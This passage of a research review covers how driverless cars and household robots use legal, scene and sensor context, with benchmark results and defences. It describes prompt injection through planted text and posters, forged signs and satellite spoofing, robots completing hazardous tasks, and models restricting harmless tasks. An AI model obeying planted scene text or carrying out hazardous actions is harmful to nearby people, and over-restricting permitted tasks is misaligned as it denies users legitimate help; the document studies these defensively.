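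Giving the models the law did not help much either. Qwen3-VL 8B, an open model, scored 35.0% on the conflicts. Prompting it to reason step by step raised that to 36.8%, and adding five passages from the official rule books raised it to 40.9%. Further training on DriveCombo's own questions brought it to 60.2%. A passage of law usually states one rule without explaining how it ranks against another, so retrieving more passages may not settle a conflict.

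The benchmark settles conflicts by a fixed order that puts pedestrian safety first, followed by emergency vehicles, officers at the scene, traffic lights, signs and road markings, with right of way and defensive driving lower down. Ma and colleagues base this order on two Chinese laws and apply it to all five countries. Some of the gain from training may therefore come from learning the benchmark's order and question style.

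The questions were also designed to be tricky, and the model that wrote them was told to produce cases in which the safest action is not the most lawful one. A sample question in its instructions marks answer B as correct, but the explanation supports answer A. Three models checked every finished question, and people checked 5% of them. The human drivers' scores suggest that few bad questions remained.

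Each question names the country, so DriveCombo does not test whether a model can tell which country's law applies. The newest models tested date from 2025, and later ones may well do better. But the tested models did so much worse when rules conflicted than when a single rule applied that an operator should measure the gap again before relying on any newer model to rank rules.

### Having a model write the formulas

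A language model can also translate the law into formulas before the car drives, so that the car runs only the formulas. *TR2MTL* (Manas, Zwicklbauer and Paschke, 2024) used language models to translate 50 traffic rules into metric temporal logic, which can express time limits. GPT-4 translated 72.91% of the rules correctly when the prompt included two examples worked out step by step, and 43.75% when the examples gave only the answers. These figures match 35 and 21 correct rules out of 48, presumably because two of the 50 served as the examples.

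The most common mistakes involved words like "and" and "or". A rule for drivers "at roundabouts and crossroads" applies at either one, but a literal translation requires the car to be at both. The researchers had also already rewritten some vague phrases by hand, replacing "under control" with a speed limit. The 72.91% figure is now old, since it comes from a 2023 version of GPT-4. *Large Language Models and Their Applications in Roadway Safety and Mobility Enhancement*, a review by Karim, Shi and colleagues (2025), lists formalising traffic rules among the tasks for which researchers often use step-by-step prompting.

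*Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation* (Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues, 2026) is a newer test on harder text. It used 20 rules that German courts had derived from the solid white line and kept their legal wording. GPT-4.1 identified who must do what, described the scene in plain language, wrote the rule in the programming language Prolog, and explained the result. It translated 15 of the 20 rules correctly. When given 19 worked examples instead of these steps, the same model translated 12 correctly, or 11 when it started from simplified English.

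With only 20 rules, a three-rule lead is weak evidence that the four steps help. The result also can't be compared directly with the 72.91%, because the rules and the target language differ. The errors are more informative. For a rule about keeping a safe distance, GPT-4.1 tended to write a condition called "safe distance" without specifying a number. It turned "stop until the light turns green" into a permanent ban, and it did not consistently record which of two conflicting rules takes priority.

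*An LLM-driven Scenario Generation Pipeline Using an Extended Scenic DSL* (2026) reports 99% accuracy in converting 50 crash reports into structured scenes, but identifies qualitative legal language as harder to formalise.

As with the overtaking rules that Esterle and colleagues encoded, somebody has to supply the missing numbers. *SanDRA* (2025) uses a formula for the German rule that a driver must be able to stop safely if the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly:

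safe distance = v² / 2a − v₁² / 2a₁ + v × t

Here v and a are the car's speed and hardest braking, v₁ and a₁ are those of the vehicle ahead, and t is the car's reaction time. Suppose both vehicles travel at 30 m/s and the car reacts in half a second. If they brake equally hard, the safe distance is 15 metres. If the vehicle ahead can brake at 10 m/s² and the car at only 8 m/s², the safe distance is 26 metres. The statute contains neither braking figure, so a language model cannot calculate the distance from the statute alone.

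### Text and formulas compared

| | Law as text, read by a language model | Hand-written formulas |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Every provision in the library, including rare ones | Only the rules that somebody has encoded |
| Updating | Replace the document | Change a number, or write and test a new formula |
| Speed | 0.67 to 2 seconds a decision for Cai and colleagues | 0.38 seconds for Halder and colleagues to plan a whole path with 12 rules |
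| Audit | Shows the provisions used and an explanation, but a second run may differ | Gives the same result every time, and a lawyer can check each formula in advance |

The best argument for giving a model the law as text is that text covers more cases than formulas do. Li and colleagues argue that traffic law has too many rules and exceptions for anyone to write all of it as formulas. Programmers tend to encode the common rules and leave out cases such as passing a school bus on a divided road. A language model given the right document can at least attempt these cases.

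Giving a model the text of the law saves the most updating work when a legislature creates a new kind of rule or an operator enters a new country. The advantage is smaller for most local changes, which alter a speed, a place or a time, because a car that encodes the law as formulas can take these from an official rule database without new code.

Formulas are best suited to rules where a mistake could kill someone. There are fairly few such rules, so experts can write each one carefully, rank it against the others and test it. The result does not vary between runs, whereas Manas and colleagues ran each translation five times and took the majority answer to reduce inconsistency. Formulas are also easier to audit. *DriveMCP* logs the passages behind each piece of advice, so an auditor can see what the model read, but the log cannot prove that the model's explanation is the real reason for its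 choice.

Several systems check a language model's output against traffic rules. *SanDRA* uses formal rules as a guardrail on the actions the model proposes, because a model may misread rules that appear only in its prompt. *MILD* retrieves rules and checks the model's output against them. This can catch a model that ignores a rule, but if the search returned the wrong state's law, the check will use that law too.

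Formulas can also help train the model. *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules* (2026) describes a driving model that learned first from expert drivers and then from a reward for obeying encoded rules. The share of rule checks it passed rose from 92.9% to 97.6%. Roughly one check in 40 still failed, so the car would need the formulas on board as well. A separate vision-language model supplied the facts for the checks, so if it misread the scene, the driving model could be rewarded for an illegal action.

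For now, language models seem most useful before the car sets off. A model can draft formulas or map entries from new laws in hours, and people can then correct them. At the accuracy that Zin and colleagues found, a quarter of the drafts would be wrong, so a reviewer would have to read all of them. On the road, a language model could help with decisions that don't have to be made quickly in scenes that no formula covers, as long as it can make the car more cautious but cannot override a formula.

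## Robots that must recognise hazards in the scene

Road agencies, weather services and other cars in the fleet can warn a driverless car about a closure or a flood. A robot in a kitchen, office or laboratory gets no such warning about, say, a bare circuit board beside a sink, which somebody may move within hours. The robot has to find the hazard with its own cameras and work out whether its next action would trigger it. Several research groups tested this ability in 2026, mostly in vision-language models, and even the best models often failed.

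### Instructions that are unsafe only in a particular room

"Smash the window" is a dangerous instruction anywhere, while "turn on the switch" is dangerous only in some rooms. Sun and Zhang define the difference formally:

- Instruction-explicit risk: h(I, K) = 1
- Environment-grounded risk: h(I, K) = 0 and h(I, K, O) = 1

I is the instruction, K is the model's general knowledge of the world, and O is what the model observes through the camera. The function h equals 1 if the information in the brackets is enough to conclude that carrying out the instruction is unsafe, and 0 otherwise.

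In one example, a user asks a robot to turn on a switch that powers a soldering iron, and the iron is resting on a wooden desk. The instruction (I) and general knowledge (K) reveal no danger, so h(I, K) = 0. Adding the camera image (O) reveals that the hot iron could set the desk alight, so h(I, K, O) = 1. The difficulty is that nothing in the instruction prompts the robot to inspect the desk.

The definition covers only hazards that the robot has already observed. If a monitor hides the iron from the camera, h(I, K, O) is also 0, and the case belongs to neither category, although the desk would still burn. A robot therefore also needs a way to decide when to look around before acting.

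Sun and Zhang's benchmark, ArmedAgent, has 36 tasks in which a coding agent controls a simulated robot arm. Judging by the reported percentages, 17 tasks involve a well-meaning user who has overlooked a danger, eight a malicious user, and 11 hostile text planted in something the agent reads. With GPT-6 Astra, the agent reached the unsafe outcome in 72% of tasks at low reasoning effort and 94% at high effort. The rate was 91% with GPT-6 Sol and 80% with GPT-6.1 Terra.

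No model refused a task or asked for confirmation. When the outcome was safe, it was because the robot had failed to do what it was told. More reasoning made the results worse because it made the robot better at completing its tasks. In the tasks with a well-meaning user, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 12 of 17 at low reasoning effort and 16 of 17 at high effort.

The numbers are small, and Sun and Zhang don't score the environment-grounded cases separately. Every task also has a harmful outcome, so a robot that refused everything would get a perfect score.

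They repeated five tasks on a real arm, once each, and the agent completed the harmful action every time. Three tasks involved offensive drawings or writing on a whiteboard. In another, the agent wiped a bare memory module with a visibly wet tissue. The last involved spilling water on a memory module, and the paper gives two inconsistent versions of it. In the main text, the robot carries a cup across the module, but the instruction printed with the photographs is to pour the liquid onto the circuit board, which states the hazard outright. The wet tissue is therefore the only clear case of environment-grounded risk on the real arm.

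### Choosing a response

Refusal is often the wrong response to a hazard. Someone who asks a robot to carry soup past a laptop still wants the soup, by a route that avoids the laptop. Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested whether models can choose among six responses:

- Proceed with the task.
- Refuse, because the goal itself is harmful.
- Ask a question, because information is missing.
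- Go ahead under stated safety constraints.
- Recover from a failure without help.
- Hand over to a person.

The benchmark has 1,092 single-image tasks, which use the first four responses, and 540 multi-step tasks with two to eight images, which use all six. An answer is fully correct only if the model picks the right response, identifies the hazard or missing information, and proposes a suitable next step. GPT-5 graded the explanations and agreed with human graders on about 93% of a sample.

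| Model | Fully correct, single image | Fully correct, multi-step | Harmless multi-step tasks it restricted | Multi-step tasks needing a safeguard that it simply continued |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 56.1% | 61.5% | 42.1% | 3.4% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | 57.2% | 26.3% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | 24.1% | 26.9% | 22.8% | 22.1% |
| RoboBrain2.0-7B | 19.6% | 9.6% | 1.8% | 88.3% |

The leading general models seldom ignored a hazard, but they often restricted safe tasks. RoboBrain2.0, a model built for robots, almost never restricted a safe task because it went ahead with nearly every task.

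The models also sometimes identified a hazard but failed to handle it properly. In multi-step tasks that required constraints, when GPT-6 Astra chose the right response and explained the risk correctly, its next step or its constraints were still inadequate in 27.1% of cases, compared with 20.2% for Claude Opus 5.5. The models also differed in when they called for help. Claude Opus 5.5 called for help with 22.2% of the failures that the robot could have fixed, while Qwen3.5-35B tried to fix 84.9% of the failures that needed a person.

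Models can answer some of the benchmark without seeing the room. On single-image tasks, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 50.3% with the instruction and the image, and 32.3% with the instruction alone. The wording of the instructions must have given away many of the answers, so the overall scores only partly measure how well models recognise risks that depend on the environment.

Images mattered more in the multi-step tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 57.4% with all inputs, 30.7% with images alone and 22.2% with the instruction alone. Removing the earlier images lowered its score by 14.3 points, which suggests that a robot needs to remember how the scene has changed as well as see it now.

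### One scene, two instructions

A test can prevent this kind of guessing by keeping the room the same and changing only the instruction. *GuardianBench* (Lu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,512 such pairs. One image shows a living room with a scented candle, a lighter, a coffee table and curtains. Lighting the candle on the coffee table is safe, but lighting it and putting it on the windowsill beside the curtains is not.

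Their definition of risk is narrower than Sun and Zhang's, because the scene also has to be harmless by itself. Experts rated the severity and likelihood of each accident from 1 to 5 and multiplied the two. A pair entered the benchmark only if the product was at least 9. This leaves out some serious dangers, since an accident of the highest severity and lowest likelihood scores only 5.

The 13 models in the main comparison approved 88.1% of the safe instructions but caught only 30.1% of the unsafe ones. On average, they judged both instructions in a pair correctly 24.1% of the time, close to the 25% expected from random guessing. But they weren't guessing randomly, because they gave both instructions the same verdict in 70% of pairs, usually approval.

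The best of the 13 models, Qwen3-VL-235B-Thinking, got 38.6% of pairs right, while Claude Opus 4.5 got 28.7% and GPT-5.2 got 15.7%. Newer models have replaced all three, and *EmbodiSafety* suggests that the newer ones approve fewer hazards. In 78% of the missed hazards, the model's explanation left out the decisive feature of the scene, such as the curtains in the living room.

Lu and colleagues trained Ministral-8B, a small open model, on the same kind of pairs, and its score on held-out pairs rose from 10.2% to 90.8%. The held-out pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, so the gain may be much smaller in other kinds of rooms.

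### A street that keeps moving

A correct judgement can come too late if the scene changes while the model is computing it. *RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect with a simulated robot that travels along pavements and over crossings on 36 city routes. At each step, a vision-language model uses the camera view to pick one of 16 moves, turns or waits. Eight models completed the routes both with the street frozen during the model's computation and with pedestrians, vehicles and traffic signals carrying on.

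| Busiest streets, average of eight models | Street paused | Street running |
|---|---|---|
| Reached the destination | 91.3% | 94.1% |
| Reached it with no collision, hazard or traffic violation | 19.8% | 0.7% |
| Collisions per trip | 3.3 | 40.7 |
| Collisions while the model was thinking | 0 | 34.3 |

A benchmark that counted only arrivals would have rated the models slightly better with the street running than with it paused. Inkling, from Thinking Machines Lab, had the fewest collisions with the street paused, but Anthropic's Claude Fable had the fewest with it running.

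Giving the models more time to reason increased collisions from 40.7 to 62.0 per trip. Their decisions got slightly better, since collisions during movement fell from 6.4 to 5.9, but collisions during thinking rose from 34.3 to 56.1. When Xu and colleagues raised Claude Fable's effort from medium to a higher setting, its progress per decision grew from 1.69 to 1.88 metres, while its response time grew from 5.8 to 51.9 seconds. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres a second covers about eight metres in 5.8 seconds and 73 metres in 51.9 seconds.

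The absolute numbers probably overstate the danger. The count includes pedestrians who walk into a waiting robot, and real people would usually step around it. The tested models also had no faster software beneath them to move the robot aside, though designers of real robots can add it. The prompts differed slightly between the two modes because the models were told whether the street would keep moving. These factors are unlikely to explain a twelvefold increase in collisions.

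Xu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B, a fast model, on trips by an expert planner and on its own earlier trips, with a fixed three-second delay before each action. On two maps not used in training, collisions fell from 17.8 per 100 metres with the untrained model to 2.0 with the trained one, and the arrival rate rose from 25% to 87.5%.

### Guardrails trained on examples of hazards

A trained guardrail model can supply the missing context. *HomeGuard* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) introduces one for household robots. Its example is an instruction to heat food in a microwave, which is safe to follow if the food is in a ceramic bowl and dangerous if the bowl is metal.

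HomeGuard first checks whether the instruction is malicious. It then draws a box around the objects the robot will handle and another around nearby objects that could make the action dangerous. Finally, it judges the risk. Its training data consists of 10,257 unsafe scenes and 5,710 safe ones, made by editing photographs of real rooms. Many differ from a partner scene in a single object, such as the bowl.

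On a separate set of 784 scenes, the larger version flagged 91.0% of the unsafe ones, compared with 67.6% for the model it started from. It gave the right reason in 74.9% of cases, up from 33.2%, and its false alarm rate fell from 32.6% to 13.1%.

HomeGuard did much worse in the tests that Cui and colleagues ran for *EmbodiSafety*. It got 25.7% of single-image tasks and 20.4% of multi-step tasks fully right, and it let the robot continue in 49.2% of the multi-step tasks that needed a safeguard. Part of the drop comes from the format, because HomeGuard learned to answer safe or unsafe, not to choose among six responses. It is harder for the format to explain why HomeGuard approved nearly half of those hazardous tasks, so the high scores on its own benchmark may not carry over to other scenes.

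Choi, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *EMBGUARD*, trained smaller guardrail models on 15,100 pairs of a generated image and an action. They varied each hazard systematically. For example, watering a plant is risky if a power strip lies below it, but moving the strip away is safe, and so is watering the plant when there is no strip. Some scenes contain two hazards, and each action triggers a different one.

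The researchers then photographed 329 scenes in real homes, laboratories and other places. The larger EMBGuard model classified 54.3% of them correctly, compared with 47.3% for its starting model and 58.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best in the comparison. On a sample that people also classified, people scored 85.6%, GPT-5.1 55.5% and EMBGuard 50.5%. Random guessing would score about 50%, since each answer is either "risky" or "safe".

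Gemini 2.5 Pro wrongly called 83.3% of EMBGuard's harmless cases risky, whereas the models in *GuardianBench* approved nearly everything. The images may explain the difference, since many of EMBGuard's harmless cases show a hazard that the action does not involve, while every *GuardianBench* scene looks harmless. The models may be judging how dangerous a room looks and giving too little weight to what the robot is about to do, which would account for both results.

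A guardrail's explanation matters as well as its verdict. Choi and colleagues passed guardrail reports to models that planned the robot's next action. When the type of risk and the hazardous objects in the report were correct, the planners chose the same fix as people 90.4% of the time. This fell to 58.6% when only the objects were wrong and to 28.4% when both were wrong.

The larger EMBGuard model takes about 0.7 seconds per check, while HomeGuard takes roughly ten seconds, although the two may have been tested on different hardware. A ten-second delay is acceptable before a robot starts to cook but too long before each step on a busy pavement.

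### Written safety rules

Developers have also tried to give robots general safety rules as text. In 2025, Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues at Google DeepMind published work on "robot constitutions", which are written rules of conduct, and a benchmark called ASIMOV. A second version of the benchmark followed the same year. Cui and colleagues group ASIMOV with tests of rule compliance and danger perception. Choi and colleagues point out that the constitutions paper discusses robot guardrails as a concept but does not build one.

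HomeGuard tested the effect of rules alone by adding its safety principles to the prompt of Qwen3-VL-4B, without further training. The model flagged 71.3% of unsafe scenes, up from 66.7%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 29.3% to 35.6%. Marking the relevant objects in the image instead raised detection to 84.7% and cut false alarms to 22.8%. The model had apparently already learned most of the rules and needed help finding the objects they applied to.

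Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, deal with this by turning the principles into rules that a program can match against a running record of the scene. The record is a graph that stores objects, their states and their relations, such as "inside" or "next to". It also gives objects general tags, so that a rag and a sponge both count as cleaning tools. A fire rule then takes this form:

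NEXTTO(flammable object, heat source)

Rules can concern a state or a combination of a state and an action. A running tap breaks a rule by itself, and the robot has to turn it off before the task ends. A dusty plate breaks a rule only when the robot is about to put food on it. The system therefore works one step ahead:

1. The planning model chooses an action and predicts the one after it.
2. The robot acts, and a vision-language model updates the record, but only for the objects involved and those next to them.
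3. A program compares the rules with the record and the predicted action.
4. If a rule matches, the program adds short instructions to the planner's prompt on how and when to remove the hazard.
5. After the task, the program checks whether the hazard was removed, and the system uses the result to improve the instructions.

If no rule matches, the prompt stays the same, so the planner does not become cautious about everything. Updating only part of the record also keeps the robot from forgetting a stove it left on in the part of the kitchen behind it.

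Sima and colleagues tested the method on IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks in which hazards emerge during the task. The table gives results for the open model Qwen3-VL-8B.

| What the model received | Tasks completed | Tasks completed with every hazard handled |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 69.3% | 18.4% |
| Safety tips and step-by-step safety reasoning | 57.6% | 30.2% |
| The matching principle, without instructions | 71.3% | 28.1% |
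| The scene record only | – | 28.0% |
| The full method | 71.3% | 48.7% |

Neither the principles nor the scene record helped much on its own. Safety tips made the model too cautious to finish some tasks. With the full method, this small model handled hazards slightly more often than GPT-5.2 (45.3%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (46.0%) did with safety tips. GPT-4o improved from 35.3% to 66.2%, but about a third of its tasks were still unfinished or unsafe.

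HomeGuard was also tested on IS-Bench, where its warnings raised the share of tasks completed safely from 29.5% to 45.7%. The planner in that test was a different version of Qwen3-VL-8B with a baseline 11 points higher, so the two results do not show which method is better.

Timing was the hardest thing to learn. Early in training, the instructions made the robot turn off the tap before the cup was full. After the system had practised on 60 tasks, the share of 90 other tasks completed safely rose from 20.0% to 42.2%.

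The method misses any hazard that its tags and relations cannot describe, however obvious it is in the image. In the soldering example, a rule could match "heat source on a flammable surface" with the predicted action "turn on". But the record must also include the fact that the switch powers the iron, which a spatial relation such as "next to" cannot express.

### Fresh readings and a check the model cannot skip

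The Thea robot system, described earlier, relies less on a model's judgement to handle its physical surroundings. Before each decision, it adds the current distances to the nearest obstacles in front, behind, left and right to the model's context. Wang and colleagues intend this to help the model take the obstacles into account when planning.

Those distances are out of date by the time the model finishes reasoning, so the movement check takes its own readings just before the base moves. If someone steps in front of the robot during the model's five seconds of reasoning, only the second readings will show them.

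In *RT-SAFE*, a check like this might have prevented some of the 6.4 collisions per trip that happened while the robot was moving, but it could not have prevented the 34.3 that happened while the robot waited for the model. Preventing those would take software that runs continuously and can move the robot out of the way without querying the model.

Thea's main check also covers only the movement of the base, and it measures only distance. It doesn't account for what an object is or what the arm is about to do to it, so a robot could keep a safe distance from the desk and still switch on the soldering iron.

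Thea has a few other protections against such hazards. The model can perform only one physical action at a time, and repeated failures stop the robot. The model can also send the user a question, for example before a borderline action, with camera views of the objects it is unsure about. This depends on the model detecting its own uncertainty, and no model asked for confirmation in Sun and Zhang's tests. Wang and colleagues list force limits, safety around people and use outside the laboratory as unsolved problems.

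A sensible design would assign each hazard to a check that can handle it in time. Ordinary code can enforce distance and speed limits continuously. A trained guardrail or compiled rules can check each new task before the robot begins, when a delay of several seconds does little harm. Actions that are hard to undo, such as applying heat or pouring liquid, could require a person's confirmation by default until guardrails perform better on real photographs.

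### What the tests show about real robots

Almost all of this evidence comes from generated images, edited photographs and simulators. Cui and colleagues explain that staging dangerous events with real robots is unsafe or impractical. HomeGuard and EMBGuard have not run on physical robots, and Sima and colleagues tested only in simulation. Thea has run on three kinds of robot. Sun and Zhang's five runs on a real arm show that such failures can happen, but they are too few to show how often.

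Generated images can make a test either too hard or too easy. Lu and colleagues also tested 16 models on 50 real photographs, each with a safe and an unsafe instruction. The models got 49.4% of these pairs right, compared with about 27% on the generated images. EMBGuard's score fell from 71.2% on generated images to 54.3% on photographs. In both studies, models that did well on one kind of image tended to do well on the other. The tests are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting how often a robot will make a mistake.

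Test images are also clearer than what a working robot sees. Cui and colleagues rejected video frames that were blurred or hid an important object. Choi and colleagues assume that the image shows every relevant hazard, and note that their guardrail would miss a lit stove outside the camera's view. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a robot is safe. Failing is stronger evidence of a problem, because a model that overlooks the curtains in a clear picture is unlikely to notice them through a moving camera with a gripper in the way.

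Hazards are also far more common in the benchmarks than in daily life. Suppose a household robot receives 1,000 instructions, ten of which are dangerous in the room where it receives them. At HomeGuard's rates on its own benchmark, the robot would catch nine of the ten and raise about 130 false alarms on the other 990. The owner would get about 14 false alarms for every real one and might well switch the guardrail off.

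## Checking that the information is authentic and that it changes behaviour

Suppliers of context have to check whether the information is true and whether the machine behaves differently because of it. An operator can receive a road closure record on time and in the right format and still send its cars the wrong way, because somebody may have forged the record or the driving software may ignore it.

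### How context can be false

Road signs are easy to tamper with because anyone can reach them. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues tested published ways of altering signs on commercial sign-recognition systems. Some worked every time against particular functions, but the overall success rate was much lower than earlier research had suggested. One likely reason is that commercial systems commonly remember where they have already recognised a sign. A method described in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (2025) made production cars recognise a false sign in 97% of test drives. The researchers recorded what appeared on the cars' displays, not how a car would have driven.

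Some traffic sign misreadings are more dangerous than others. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition using N-version with Weighted Voting* (2025) contrasts a speed limit of 20 misread as 70, which could make a car speed up, with a school crossing sign misread as a cycle crossing sign, which still warns the car to take care.

Jamming blocks satellite positioning signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeits that make the receiver calculate a false position. *Interference in European Skies* (UT Austin Radionavigation Laboratory, 2025) cites a report by six European countries that interference has affected almost 123,000 flights. On 25 November 2026, the European Union's aviation safety agency, EASA (2026), listed the 43 regions of airspace most affected in the previous week, including Warsaw, Helsinki and Cairo.

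A false position also gives a machine on the ground the wrong regulatory context, because the machine looks up the correct rules for the wrong street. Unlike a machine that relies on satellites alone, a robotaxi has some protection because it also finds its position by matching laser scans to a map.

Map and rule data can be wrong because a clerk mistyped an order, a file lost records in transit, or an intruder changed the data on a server, and the car cannot distinguish between these causes.

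Vision-language models may also treat the words on a poster as an order, because they process the user's instruction together with any text visible in the scene. *Devil in the Lens* (2026), a study of such models on wearable devices, found that they still have trouble telling text in the surroundings from what the user wants. Planted text was most effective when the model had to make a judgement or give guidance, for example about navigation or safety.

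### What a signature establishes

The usual defence against forged messages is a digital signature. The sender computes it from the message with a private key, and anyone who has the matching public key can detect a change of even one character. An authority that the receiver trusts issues a certificate linking the public key to a legitimate sender. *A Security Credential Management System for V2X Communications* (2018) describes the US design, in which each vehicle signs the safety messages giving its time, position and speed, and receiving vehicles verify the signature before they act.

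*Comparison of Credential Management Systems* (Chen, 2026) covers the American, European and Chinese systems. In all three, a device first obtains an enrolment certificate, which establishes its identity, and then uses it to request the authorisation certificates with which it signs messages. The certificate formats are now compatible, but each system has its own default signature method, so a receiver that works across borders has to support several.

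Keys can also leak, so 5GAA's *Credential Management Supporting V2X Commercial Deployments* (2025) includes a misbehaviour authority and a signer of revocation lists among the roles for such a system. Revocation lists identify certificates that receivers should no longer accept. A car that has been out of coverage may hold an old list and accept a certificate that the authority has since revoked.

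Suppose a roadside unit sends a car a signed message that the ramp is closed. The car should do the following before it relies on the message:

1. Trace the certificate to an authority it trusts, and look for the certificate on the revocation list.
2. Verify the signature.
3. Confirm that the certificate allows its holder to announce closures, which an ordinary car's certificate should not.
4. Compare the message's issue and expiry times with its own clock.
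5. Confirm that the sender has power over that road.

Without the fourth step, somebody could resend last week's genuine closure message, and its signature would still be valid. Checking expiry requires a correct clock, and many machines get their time from satellites. EASA lists time shifts as a symptom of spoofing, so a car needs a second source of both time and position. ISO defines named variables for the refresh intervals and response times of electronic traffic rules, and a contract with a data supplier could set limits on them.

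A valid signature shows who sent the message and that nobody has changed it since, but not that the message is true. If a clerk enters the wrong hours, the council's signature on the message will still be valid.

Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system, has a similar limit. It has signed its navigation data since July 2025, and since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU have had to have a tachograph that can use the signature. According to the European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026), the signature lets a receiver identify false navigation data but does not prevent spoofing or protect against jamming. A receiver calculates its position from the timing of the signals as well as the data they carry, and a separate service to authenticate the ranging signal itself is still to come.

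### Comparing sources and applying plausibility limits

Plausibility limits can catch some false information, whether it has a valid signature or is unsigned. EASA looks for pairs of aircraft positions that imply a physically impossible speed. A car should likewise discard a satellite reading that puts it 600 metres from its position one second earlier, which implies a speed of 2,160 km/h. A false position that drifts by one metre a second would pass this test, so the car also has to compare satellite readings with its wheel rotation and the map.

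To detect jamming, EASA looks for several aircraft in the same area that report poor position quality after having a good signal earlier in their flights, because a single aircraft reporting it may have a faulty receiver. A fleet operator could likewise treat a loss of position as interference if it affects ten cars on the same block, and as a fault to repair if it affects only one.

Comparing sources works only if they are independent. Maps from two companies that copy the same county feed will agree even when the feed is wrong. *Robust and Safe Traffic Sign Recognition* has several recognition models vote on each sign, which helps if the models make different mistakes. Models that learned from similar photographs may all misread the same altered sign. Comparing a model's reading with the authority's database is a better check, because one fault is unlikely to affect both in the same way.

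### Text in the scene informs but does not command

A machine cannot ignore text in its surroundings, since a board reading "road closed" is often the best available evidence of a closure. It is safer to treat such text as an observation than as an instruction. The software records what the board says and where it stands, but the words cannot change the machine's task, limits or checks.

A stop sign binds drivers because a statute gives it authority, and the sign marks where the statute applies. A car's software can therefore hold a fixed list of the sign types that have legal effect and what each one requires. A handwritten instruction for driverless cars to ignore the speed limit matches nothing on the list, so it has no effect on the car.

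Instructing the model in its prompt to distrust posters would not be enough, because the same model has to interpret both the instruction and the poster. Checks in ordinary code, like those in Thea, are safer because the model can "neither skip nor persuade" them, as Wang and colleagues put it. A poster could still mislead Thea's model about where to go, but it could not disable the free-space check.

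### Unverified messages may add caution but not remove it

Even with these defences, a car will receive messages that it cannot verify in time. A widely useful rule is that an unverified message may make the machine more cautious but never less. For speeds and places, the rule is simple to compute:

permitted speed = min(verified limit, unverified limit)

permitted area = verified area ∩ unverified area

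The symbol ∩ means the places in both areas. If the verified limit is 50 km/h, an unverified message giving a limit of 30 slows the car to 30, but one giving 80 leaves it at 50. An unverified report can also close a ramp to the car but cannot reopen one that the road agency has closed.

The rule has to be in code, because a learned model may not follow it. In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) inserted sentences into the text that their driving model reads before planning the next three seconds. A warning about a pedestrian shortened the planned path by 0.46 metres when a pedestrian was present and by 0.49 metres when there was none. For a waiting car, "Road ahead is free" lengthened the path by 0.64 metres on a free road and by 0.55 metres on a blocked one. No car drove these plans, which were for recorded scenes, but false permission changed them about as much as a false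 warning did.

California's emergency directives suit the caution-only rule because the company has little time to check who sent one. It could clear the area at once and then ring the dispatch centre on a known number. The company would lose some trips to a hoax, but a delay during a real fire could put a car among the hoses. It should ignore any message that lifts the directive early until it has confirmed that message.

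A car cannot easily verify some permissions. For example, a flagger may wave traffic past a red light, and a car that followed the rule strictly would stay at the light and block the road. A remote assistant could confirm the flagger's role from the camera images, or an official could speak to the company's staff through the car's voice link. Both take time and depend on a person being free to answer.

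Stopping in a fast lane can be more dangerous than continuing. Designers should therefore limit what an unverified message can trigger, for example to choosing another route, slowing to a speed within the range of surrounding traffic, or asking for help.

A false alarm does the most harm when it affects many cars at once. If a false flood report made 700 cars stop and ask for assistance, 70 assistants, about as many as Waymo has had on duty, would need ten minutes to answer them all at one minute each. Anyone who can send such reports can stop a fleet without forging a signature. An operator can reduce the harm by letting unverified reports expire after a few minutes, restricting each to a small area, and requiring a second source before the whole fleet responds. A car that approaches slowly and finds the road dry can then cancel the alarm for the others, if its own report is signed.

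### Running the same scenario with different context

True information is useless if the planning software ignores it. An operator can test for this by running the same scenario with the context record present, absent, late or wrong, and keeping everything else the same, including the road, the traffic and the software version.

In a hypothetical example, an operator simulates the closed ramp under each condition, using the same 100 variations of traffic and light. The ramp is always closed, with a sign and cones at the entrance.

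| Closure record | Entered the ramp | Stopped in a live lane | Took another route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Present: arrives before departure | 0 | 0 | 100 |
| Absent | 6 | 9 | 85 |
| Late: arrives 50 metres before the ramp | 5 | 22 | 73 |
| Wrong: shows the ramp as open | 20 | 4 | 76 |

The first two rows show that the record changes behaviour. If it had no effect, all six entries would occur in the runs without it only about 1.4% of the time. If both rows had six entries, the record would not be affecting the decision, however accurate it was. The operator would then check whether the record reached the car, whether the software matched it to the right ramp, and whether the planner gave it enough weight.

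The late record barely reduces entries but more than doubles stops in a live lane. At 40 mph a planned stop takes about 41 metres, so a warning at 50 metres leaves about half a second before the stop must begin. A test that counted only entries would have missed the harm from the extra stops.

The last row shows a breach of the caution-only rule. A false "open" record should cause no more entries than having no record, because the sign and cones are still there. But entries rise from six to 20, which means the record has made the car give less weight to what its cameras detect. The operator should also test the opposite error, where the ramp is open but the record shows it as closed, and count the unnecessary detours.

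Cones can hide a car's failure to use the record. If the car avoids the ramp in every run, with or without the record, the operator has learned only that the car's cameras work. Removing the cones and the sign, as wind might, leaves the record as the car's only source of information about the ramp.

### What tests of driving models have found

Researchers have run parts of this procedure on models that produce language and a driving path together. *Less is More* (2025) ran the simplest version, comparing driving performance with and without a scene description in the prompt, and found a negligible difference. The camera image probably already contained most of the information in the description. The result might have been different for a fact that a camera cannot capture, such as a closure that starts in ten minutes.

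*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) replaced the images of a scene with contradictory ones and found that the trained model's planning was "effectively visually inert". A car using such a model could pass many tests on recorded drives while almost ignoring the road ahead.

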